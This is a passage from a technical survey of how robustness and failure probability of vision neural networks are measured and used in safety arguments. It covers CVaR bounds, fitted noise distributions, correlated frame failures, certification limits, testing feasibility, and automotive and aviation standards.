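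*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) instead considers all distributions with a given mean and covariance, which testers can often estimate from data. Suppose the stop sign's margin score has a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 under random perturbations. If the score is Gaussian, the failure probability is Φ(−3), or 0.13%. But a score that is 0 for 10% of perturbations and −1.67 for the rest has the same mean and standard deviation, and its failure probability is 10%, the highest that this mean and standard deviation allow.

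Kishida bounds the conditional value-at-risk over the whole ambiguity set without sampling. The method describes each ReLU with quadratic inequalities and solves a semidefinite programme, a kind of optimisation over matrices. The main matrix has one row for every input and hidden unit, plus one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels therefore needs 3,073 rows before counting any hidden units, so the method suits much smaller networks than those in most image tests. If the programme finds no solution, the network may still be safe, because the method's condition for safety is sufficient but not necessary.

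### Measures between the average and the worst case

The measure proposed by Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), keeps the distribution fixed but gives more weight to high losses:

‖L‖_q = (E[L^q])^(1/q)

The q-norm of the loss, (E[loss^q])^(1/q), is the average loss at q = 1. As q grows, it approaches the highest loss, ignoring losses that occur with probability zero. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on almost every draw but 10 on one draw in a million. The q-norm is then about 0.1 at q = 1, 2.5 at q = 10 and 8.7 at q = 100.

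For a single image, this measure adds information beyond the failure probability p only if the loss is graded. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct answer, the measure equals p^(1/q), which ranks images in the same order as p.

Direct sampling underestimates the measure at high q because it rarely encounters the losses that dominate the average. Rice and colleagues therefore draw samples with density proportional to L^t times the original density, and raise t from 0 to q in equal steps. At t = 0 these are ordinary random draws, and at higher t they concentrate where the loss is high. The geometric mean of the sampled losses estimates the measure, because

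log ‖L‖_q = (1/q) ∫ E_t[log L] dt, taken from 0 to q

where E_t is the average under the distribution at step t. For pixel noise, the samples make Hamiltonian moves and bounce off the edges of the perturbation set. As with multilevel splitting, the estimate can be too low if the samples never reach a region of high loss.

The table gives the average results over CIFAR-10 images for uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value.

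| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On PGD attacks | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network with ordinary training has the lower loss at q = 1 but the higher loss at q = 10, so weighting bad draws even modestly more reverses the comparison. At q = 1,000, its loss is still far below its loss under attack. Direct sampling with 500 draws gave an estimate of only 1.216 for the loss at q = 1,000.

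Rice and colleagues also tested flips, small rotations, scaling and cropping. For the network with ordinary training, the loss rose from 0.444 at q = 1 to 4.889 at q = 1,000, close to the highest loss found, 5.625. This fits the earlier finding that random sampling finds bad cases much more easily when a perturbation has few parameters. But the 5.625 came from the same kind of sampling, so the true maximum could be higher.

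Robey and colleagues object that q is hard to choose because it has no clear relation to how robust a model is. Their own parameter, the tolerance level ρ, has a direct meaning as the share of random perturbations on which failure is acceptable. For a graded loss, they define the ρ-essential supremum as the lowest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. This number does not depend on how high the loss goes within the tolerated share. Conditional value-at-risk includes those losses, and they minimise it during training because it is the tightest convex upper bound on the ρ-essential supremum.

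A tolerance level doesn't protect against a wrong distribution. An image with a failure probability of 1% under the assumed distribution passes at ρ = 1%, but if the true density can be up to 50 times the assumed one, the model could fail on that image half the time. To guarantee a true failure probability of at most 1%, the tester would have to set ρ to 0.02%.

Robustness can be much easier to achieve when a classifier may fail on even a tiny fraction ρ of perturbations than when it may fail on none. Robey and colleagues analyse two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with perturbations spread evenly over a ball. For any fixed ρ between 0 and 1/2, the best linear classifier's error rate under their criterion exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error rate by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. At ρ = 0, the excess doesn't shrink. This advantage has the same cause as the √d law,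 so it would disappear if real perturbations tended to point towards the other class.

### Fitting the least favourable distribution

Non-parametric probabilistic robustness, the measure that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2026, takes the minimum over an ambiguity set A:

R(x) = inf over distributions ω in A of P(correct answer after a perturbation drawn from ω)

Averaged over images, R is at most the accuracy under any fixed distribution in A, because the minimum is over all distributions in A. It is at least the worst-case accuracy, because if no perturbation makes the model fail on an image, the model has no failures on it under any distribution.

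If A contains every distribution on the perturbation set, R equals worst-case accuracy. Whenever an image has a failing perturbation, some distribution in A puts all its weight there, so R is zero for that image. Requiring distributions to have a density doesn't prevent this, because a density can be confined to a failing region of any nonzero volume. R can differ from worst-case accuracy only if A limits how far a distribution can concentrate, as the factor c does.

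A milder restriction requires the same distribution for every image, as for noise that doesn't depend on the scene. The lowest accuracy under any such distribution is then the accuracy under the single perturbation that causes the most errors across all images, which is how Hendrycks and Dietterich define worst-case robustness.

Wang and colleagues estimate the minimum by training a small network to produce harmful distributions:

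1. Take a training image that the classifier labels correctly, and give the small network the image's features, its label, both or neither.
2. Use the output as the weights, means and covariances of K Gaussian components in a space of 128 or 256 dimensions.
3. Draw 32 samples from this mixture, enlarge them to the size of the image, and compress their values to fit the pixel limit.
4. Add them to the image and adjust the small network to raise the classifier's margin scores.
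5. After 50 passes through the training images, fix the small network and measure accuracy on test images by direct sampling.

Choosing one component at random would block the gradients, so during training the method blends the components with random weights that gradually concentrate on one of them.

The table shows the share of correct answers that stayed correct when each pixel value changed by up to 16/255. The fitted distributions had seven components and depended on both the image and its label.

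| Dataset and network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Fitted distribution | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 97.21% | 95.28% | 76.29% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.94% | 92.42% | 86.84% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.36% | 89.08% | 74.53% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 91.48% | 86.51% | 58.65% | 0.02% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 95.17% | 92.26% | 53.20% | 0.00% |

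For the first network, the failure rate rose from 2.8% under uniform noise to 23.7% under the fitted distribution, a factor of 8.5. At a limit of 8/255, it rose from 0.7% to 9.0%, a factor of 13.

The choice of distribution can also change which network looks better. Over all CIFAR-10 test images, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training was about 85% accurate under uniform noise, compared with 72% for one trained on PGD attacks. Under the fitted distributions, the figures were about 67% and 69%. The fit may have been weaker for the PGD-trained network because the fitting used image features from a network with ordinary training.

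### Why the fitted distribution misses the minimum

Wang and colleagues present their estimate as conservative, but like accuracy under attack, it is only an upper bound on the true minimum. Their results show that better fits exist. With seven components and a limit of 16/255, a distribution that depended on the image and the label left 76.27% of correct answers intact, while one that depended only on the label left 64.88%. The first kind includes the second as a special case, so its true minimum is at most 64.88%, and its training must have stopped at least 11 points above that minimum.

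Several features of the method contribute to this:

- Enlarging the samples restricts the distributions to smooth patterns. When the researchers drew label-dependent noise directly at full size, only 36.92% of correct answers survived. They left this version out of the main tests because its training was unstable and needed far more parameters.
- A mixture with few components can't represent every distribution. Going from three to seven to twelve components lowered the result from 78.59% to 76.27% to 73.11%, with no sign of levelling off.
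- Gradient training can settle at a local optimum. In a small test with one component, the surviving share fell from 50% after 100 passes to 34% after 500, while the main tests used 50.

Measured robustness also depends on the choice of image features. ResNet-50 appeared to be the most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks when the small network used ResNet-50's own features, keeping 86.81% of its correct answers. With features from ResNet-18, ResNet-50 kept 80.12%. Much of its apparent advantage over ResNet-18 therefore came from a poor fit.

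Wang and colleagues prove that the best mixture's result exceeds the true minimum by at most η, the largest total variation distance between any distribution in the ambiguity set and the nearest mixture. If the set includes distributions that put all their weight on one perturbation, η is 1 and the bound is 100 percentage points, because a smooth mixture gives any single perturbation zero probability. The bound also holds only for the best possible mixture, which training may not find.

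For most of these networks, the minimum accuracy over all distributions within the pixel limit was already known. It is zero for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, because AutoAttack made the network misclassify every image. The 76.29% figure depends on which smooth mixtures the method could represent and find, and the experiment did not relate those mixtures to real camera noise. To get a figure for a particular camera, a tester would have to base the ambiguity set on measurements, for example by limiting how much more often strong noise occurs than the test assumes.

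Even the true minimum covers only perturbations within the set. Under the benchmark's mildest motion blur, the TinyImageNet ResNet-18 still correctly classified 33.78% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 53.20% under the fitted distribution. Motion blur can change pixels near sharp edges by far more than 16/255, so no distribution limited to changes within that bound would have included it.

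## What each quantity can support in a safety argument

Suppose a car's sign reader classifies ten frames a second and misreads one in 10,000 on average. In an hour of driving, it would misread an expected 3.6 of 36,000 frames. That number doesn't show whether the car is safe, because the effect of misreadings also depends on their timing. Five misreadings that might have no effect when scattered over an afternoon might make the car miss a stop sign if they happened in a row.

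A safety argument connects the measured number to a claim about harm. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents such arguments as a tree. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Narrower claims support it, including one about how often the perception component fails, and test results support these narrower claims. Each step depends on premises that a reviewer can challenge.

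### Setting a limit for the component

Analysts start from the hazards. Dong and colleagues look for them by applying guide words such as "too much", "too little" and "no" to each thing the system should do. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can combine to cause each hazard, and choose component failure probabilities that keep the hazard within its limit.

The limit is a policy choice. UK practice requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, taking into account the cost of reducing it further. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues expect many systems that use machine learning to be compared with average human performance.

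Pai derives a limit on how often an aircraft's detector can miss "No Entry" signs during taxiing. The detector backs up a pilot who is also looking for the signs, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, which may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. The detector's share of this is a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign per taxi operation. The system examines 12 frames on each approach and confirms a sign if at least six contain a detection. If the frames are independent, the detector can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of frames and still meet this limit. Pai sets the maximum at 10%.

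A requirement this loose may seem odd for a safety system, but the pilot and the 12 frames do much of the work.

### Perturbations the test leaves out

A measured failure probability applies only to the set of perturbations the tester chose. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 factors that can degrade a car camera's images, including ageing electronics, lens scratches and windscreen distortion. Some tend to occur together, such as scratches and obstructions on the lens. A test with Gaussian noise and blur includes few of these factors.

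Suppose a share u of frames in operation have perturbations outside the set, and the failure probability on the rest is p. Even if the model fails on every untested frame, the overall failure probability is at most

(1 − u)p + u

If p is one in a million and u is one in 1,000, this bound is about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the untested frames. Further draws from the same set can't reduce that part. The developer has to widen the set or make u smaller, for example by inspecting camera mounts or having the car stop relying on the sign reader when the image is badly degraded.

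The developer also needs to justify the distribution over the set, because a reviewer can always object that nobody knows how often each perturbation occurs. The developer can respond with measurements from the camera and a limit on how wrong they could be. If the true density is at most 50 times the assumed one, the 3.6 misreadings an hour could be as many as 180, and the developer has to use that higher figure in the rest of the argument.

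### Test images that represent operation

The average failure probability over test images predicts the failure rate on the road only if the images resemble the operational distribution, the distribution of scenes and conditions the deployed system will meet. Dong and colleagues note that developers usually balance training data across classes so that the model does well on each, which underrepresents common classes and overrepresents rare ones.

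Suppose a model misreads one daytime frame in 100,000 and one night-time frame in 1,000. If 1% of the test images show night scenes, the average failure probability over the test set is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If 10% of driving is at night, the true average is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times as high. A tester who knows both shares can reweight the results, but this corrects only for conditions that someone recorded.

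Dong and colleagues build the operational distribution into the estimate itself. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and write the probability λ of misclassifying the next input as

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an operational input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the failure probability for inputs within that cell. The method has four steps:

1. Choose cells small enough that, judging by the collected data, no cell contains two true classes.
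2. Estimate each Opᵢ by smoothing the collected data into a continuous density.
3. Estimate each λᵢ by direct sampling, or by multilevel splitting if failures are rare.
4. Add up the products and combine the uncertainties of the estimates.

The formula has room for both kinds of evidence, because a certificate that covers a whole cell sets its λᵢ to zero.

The researchers tried the method on three artificial datasets of points in a square, one of them from a challenge problem posed by Siemens Mobility.

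| Dataset | Error on test points | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test points came from the operational distribution, their error rate would already estimate λ, so the lower figures in the last column need an explanation. One likely cause is that the method labels each empty cell with the model's most frequent prediction there, so an empty cell that the model gets wrong throughout counts as free of failures. The sparse dataset, which leaves more cells empty, has the largest gap.

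The published confidence bounds also look too tight. The paper's formula sets the upper bound at the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations, but the reported bounds match the estimate plus 1.96 times the value in the variance column. If that column contains variances, the bound for the Siemens data is about 0.9%, not the reported 0.49%.

The space of possible images has too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each collected image with a second network, estimate the density of the compressed images, and test cells around a random sample of them. They weight each result by its density. The method also assumes that the collected images came from the operational distribution. If they did, common scenes already supply more of the sample, and the weights count their frequency twice. Suppose two equally varied kinds of scene make up 90% and 10% of operation, with failure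 probabilities of 0.01% and 1%. The true average is 0.109%, but the weighted estimate is about 0.022%.

### A bound that survives retraining

The zero-failure bound of 3/N is valid for one model and one test. In practice, a developer who finds failures retrains the network and tests it again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, so nobody can assume the repaired program is at least as reliable as before. This is a serious concern for vision models because retraining can change every weight in a network.

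Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a version will pass by luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with fresh draws and a failure probability exactly at the limit. If each version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer can keep that overall chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% among the 20 tests, which allows each a 0.25% chance of a lucky pass. Each test then needs only about twice as many draws without a failure.

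Dependence between frames can weaken the bound much more. Suppose a tester sees no misreadings in three million video frames, but the frames come in runs of 50 that always succeed or fail together. The video then contains only 60,000 independent trials, and the bound is 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the 10⁻⁶ that three million independent frames would give.

### Frames that fail together

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, convert a failure probability per input into one over time. If a program processes K inputs an hour and fails on each independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

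1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

The car's sign reader misreads a frame with probability p = 10⁻⁴ and processes K = 36,000 frames an hour, so the expected number of misreadings is 3.6 an hour. If misreadings are independent, 97% of hours contain at least one. If they come in runs of 50 frames, only about 7% of hours contain any.

Many systems combine several frames before they act, which helps only if the frames don't all fail together. Suppose the car passes 200 signs an hour, each sign appears in five frames, and the car misses a sign only if it misreads all five. The table shows how much the rate of missed signs depends on which frames fail. In every row, the average failure probability is 10⁻⁴ per frame.

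| Where the misreadings occur | Probability of five in a row | Missed signs in a million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with the same probability for every sign | 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| On one sign in 100, in 1% of its frames | 10⁻¹² | 0.0002 |
| On one sign in 1,000, in 10% of its frames | 10⁻⁸ | 2 |
| On one sign in 10,000, in all of its frames | 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 |

In the second and third rows, the noise is still independent from frame to frame. The probability rises only because some signs are harder to read than others. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate teams write for the same task. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other programs are more likely to fail on it too. To justify a figure near 10⁻²⁰, a developer would have to show that the noise is independent and that no sign is much harder to read than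 average. The second claim is false if even one sign is faded and behind a branch.

Pai concedes that successive frames of one approach are correlated and that the independence model can't be used to verify the detector. Pai still uses the model to set the requirements and says that these meet the safety limit by construction, which is true only if the frames are independent. With independent frames and a 10% miss rate per frame, the detector would miss a sign on about one approach in 20,000. If all 12 frames always succeeded or failed together, it would miss a sign on one approach in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

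The simplest remedy is to count approaches instead of frames. A tester can check Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation by recording whole approaches and noting whether the system confirmed the sign in each one. About 15,000 independent approaches (180,000 frames) without a missed sign would support the limit at 95% confidence. Approaches at one airport on one foggy morning would not be independent, so the recordings have to cover many days and places.

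### From a misreading to harm

Some misreadings are more dangerous than others. Dong and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where reading red as green is dangerous but reading green as red is mostly a nuisance. A failure probability that counts both errors equally can make the more dangerous of two models look safer.

The target for the whole system shows how much protection the other components must provide. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) uses one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. At 100 km/h, the car in the example processes 360 frames per kilometre and misreads 0.036 of them on average. The system meets the target only if no more than one misreading in 36,000 leads to an undesired event.

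A developer who relies on the driver to catch the model's errors needs the driver's error rate in the conditions where the model fails. For example, a developer might argue that only one misreading in 100 matters and that the driver overlooks only one in 100 of those, which would leave 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous events an hour. This holds only if the driver is as alert to the model's errors as to any other event. If the model misreads signs mainly in fog, when the driver overlooks half of the misreadings, the rate is 50 times higher.

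Abbaspour and colleagues show how a safety analysis can rely too heavily on the driver. Their example is a module that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. A conventional analysis puts the module in the lowest category, which has no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. But if the module mistakes an ordinary road for a motorway, it can lead the driver to let go of the wheel on a road the system can't handle. A separate analysis of hazards that arise without any malfunction showed that this error could cause severe injuries.

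### Someone who chooses the perturbation

A low failure probability offers no protection against an attacker, who can search for one of the rare failures in advance.

Whether small worst-case pixel changes matter depends on what an attacker can access. To change thousands of pixel values by exact amounts, an attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the network, and could then replace the whole image. A sticker on a sign requires no such access, but it changes a few pixels by far more than the limits in most certificates, so proofs about small pixel changes don't cover it.

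Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, consider an attack in which a sticker on a vehicle makes a network see an empty road. They rate the impact as high, because the attack could cause a crash, the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the overall risk as high. A safety argument that assumes no attacker therefore needs evidence for that assumption, such as restricted access to the site where the system operates. Such evidence would be hard to find for public roads.

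### What a worst-case result supports

A certificate makes several of these premises unnecessary. The model can't fail on the certified image under any perturbation in the perturbation set, so the argument doesn't need assumptions about how perturbations are distributed within the set, whether perturbed frames of that image are dependent, or whether an attacker chooses them from within the set.

A certificate covers only perturbations inside the set it was proved for. At 10 frames per second, if one frame in 1,000 has a perturbation outside that set, the guarantee doesn't cover 36 frames an hour, even if the model has a certificate for every image. The true label also has to stay the same throughout the set, or the proof may guarantee a wrong answer.

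The guarantee also covers only the images tested, and the car will encounter others. To extend the argument to those, the tester has to treat the certified images as a sample. If 10,000 images drawn independently from the operational distribution all receive certificates, then at 95% confidence at most 0.03% of operational images can't receive one. If the network instead passed one random perturbation per image, the same upper bound would apply to its mean failure probability. The certificates support a stronger claim because they hold for every distribution over the allowed perturbations, but that claim still depends on the distribution of images. Even with the 0.03% bound, up to 11 frames an hour could lack a certificate. Current networks are much further from full coverage. At a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues was about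 40%.

Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a proof can contain an error, in which case the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. More fundamentally, they note that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For instance, a certificate for Gaussian blur does not cover the blur from raindrops on the lens if they spread the light differently.

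For a small network with a few numerical inputs, a proof can cover every possible input. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) separates evidence that a program is perfect from evidence that its failure rate is below some positive number. A full proof is evidence of perfection, and reviewers can combine it with testing. Suppose they are 99% confident that the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, in which case the network never fails. If testing supports a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ even if the proof or its assumptions are wrong, the overall failure probability is at most 1% of 10⁻⁴, or one in a million.

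An attack that finds a failure refutes the claim that the model never fails on that perturbation set, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs. A developer who argues that nobody will encounter that particular noise pattern may be right, but needs to measure the failure probability to support the argument.

### Whether worst-case robustness matters without an attacker

Zhao links worst-case robustness to the security of the whole system and failure probability to its safety. Zhao argues that some risk is acceptable in every practical application, so without an attacker it is enough to show that the failure probability is below a threshold. Zhao also stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, and that nobody has yet established a rigorous method for turning a model's failure probability into a claim about the system.

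Engstrom and colleagues argue that worst-case robustness matters even if nobody is attacking, since objects turn and shift within the frame in ordinary use. Dong and colleagues assign the two methods different jobs. Repairing failures requires a method that finds as many as possible, while assessing reliability requires one that finds failures in proportion to how often they occur. An attack is good at the first job, but the number of failures it finds depends more on the search than on how often failures occur on the road.

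Pai rejects the separation between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Engineers of conventional aircraft software treat a program's failure to handle abnormal inputs as a sign of inadequate requirements. Pai argues that if a vision model fails under glare, its developers should likewise have included glare in the operating conditions and the input distribution. The failure probability would then cover both ordinary and perturbed images, with part of the permitted error set aside for perturbations.

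The disagreement depends partly on how long a perturbation lasts. Sensor noise is new in every frame, so a harmful pattern with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is gone by the next frame. Zhao's position is convincing for perturbations of this kind. But a slipped camera mount stays out of place, so if the model misreads signs at that angle, the car can misread similar signs every day until someone repairs the mount.

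A probability can still describe this risk if the tester counts cars instead of frames. Suppose one car in 1,000 has a slipped camera mount, and all angles up to 30° either way are equally likely. If the model fails on 3% of that range, about three cars in 100,000 have the problem. An average over frames would hide that nearly all the failures occur in these few cars. A search over angles would find the failing ones before any car had the problem, so there is good reason to run one even when there is no attacker.

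### How low a failure rate testing can show

Some safety targets require failure rates far lower than testing can confirm. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical aircraft systems. This requirement is reasonable, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

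They ask what an observer can conclude from a test without failures. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that the system will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of surviving the next million is 0.1%. For a 50% chance of surviving the next 10⁹ hours, the tester needs 10⁹ hours without a failure, about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear even with 10,000 copies running at once.

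At ten frames a second, a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per frame. Multilevel splitting can estimate probabilities this small for random perturbations of one photograph, but a claim about the model in operation also requires new images, which can't be obtained by perturbing old ones.

Simulated scenes could supply the missing images. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but they say other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct. For vision, the simulated images also have to cause failures as often as real ones do. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator fails to reveal a serious weakness, a billion more simulated frames won't remove that risk.

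Developers often hope to reach low failure rates by combining unreliable components. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote once a second, each failing with probability 10⁻⁶ per run. If the versions fail independently, the system's probability of failure over an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If they always fail together, it is 0.36%. Confirming independence by testing takes as long as testing the complete system, because any two versions must fail together less often than the whole system is allowed to fail. The same difficulty applies to three networks trained on similar images.

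A good record with earlier products gives only limited support to a safety argument for a new one. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and the observer started with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after ten successes the next product still has about an 8% chance of missing its target.

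People often cite the 1993 paper for a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per use. Its authors wrote in 2011 that they had never proposed one, and that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation is demanding but feasible. No test described here can show that a perception component meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour without help from other components.

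### What standards and guidance require

Car makers work with several overlapping standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but not well enough. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 adds requirements for AI components. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers have to derive safety requirements from a hazard analysis and from properties such as robustness, link them to requirements for the data, and test the component both alone and inside the vehicle. They also have to monitor it after release and approve it again after any change, including retraining, which can invalidate earlier tests.

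Abbaspour and colleagues write a sample robustness requirement for the module that checks whether hands-off driving is allowed. The module's accuracy must fall by less than 1% under position errors of up to 5 metres, blurred or noisy camera frames, and light to moderate rain or fog. The requirement sets no limits on the blur or noise and gives no distribution, so a tester can't calculate either random or worst-case accuracy from it, and a developer could pass by choosing mild blur.

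The module's reliability requirement sets two mismatched limits on errors. At least 99% of classifications must be correct, and no more than one may be false in ten hours. The module produces at least five outputs a second, or at least 180,000 in ten hours. If every output counts, 99% accuracy would allow at least 1,800 errors in that time, which makes the second limit at least 1,800 times as strict as the first.

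Pavlitska and colleagues also summarise UL 4600 and the ISO/IEC 24029 series. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, lists vulnerability to attacks as a challenge and requires a rigorous justification of safety claims. The ISO/IEC 24029 series is specifically about the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical assessment methods, and its second, from 2023, covers formal methods, which include certificates.

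The second stage of AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on safety arguments for machine learning, requires developers to write performance requirements and robustness requirements that define the conditions under which the performance must hold. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that existing frameworks don't explain how to identify all of those conditions. They propose listing combinations of camera faults in a table and requiring the model to perform well in every row. The table has 108 rows for faults that arise from use, such as scratches and knocks.

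This approach is partly a worst-case test, since one bad row is enough to fail the model, and partly an average, since each row can contain many images. It doesn't require knowing how common each row is, but without those frequencies it can't produce an overall failure rate. The number of rows also grows quickly when types of fault are combined. Shahbeigi and colleagues make a separate table for each of five types, with 12 to 108 rows each. Combining all five would give about 81 million rows, and they leave choosing the most important ones to future work.

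Aviation has traditionally avoided failure probabilities for software. Pai explains that the existing guidelines instead require a more rigorous development process where a failure would do more harm. For machine learning, regulators have started moving towards numerical measures. The 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposes relating a model's performance metrics to the aircraft's safety objectives. According to Pai, the paper doesn't make clear which metrics to use, what values are acceptable or how to derive those values from a safety objective. Industry committees in Europe and the United States were still drafting a joint standard when Pai wrote in 2025.
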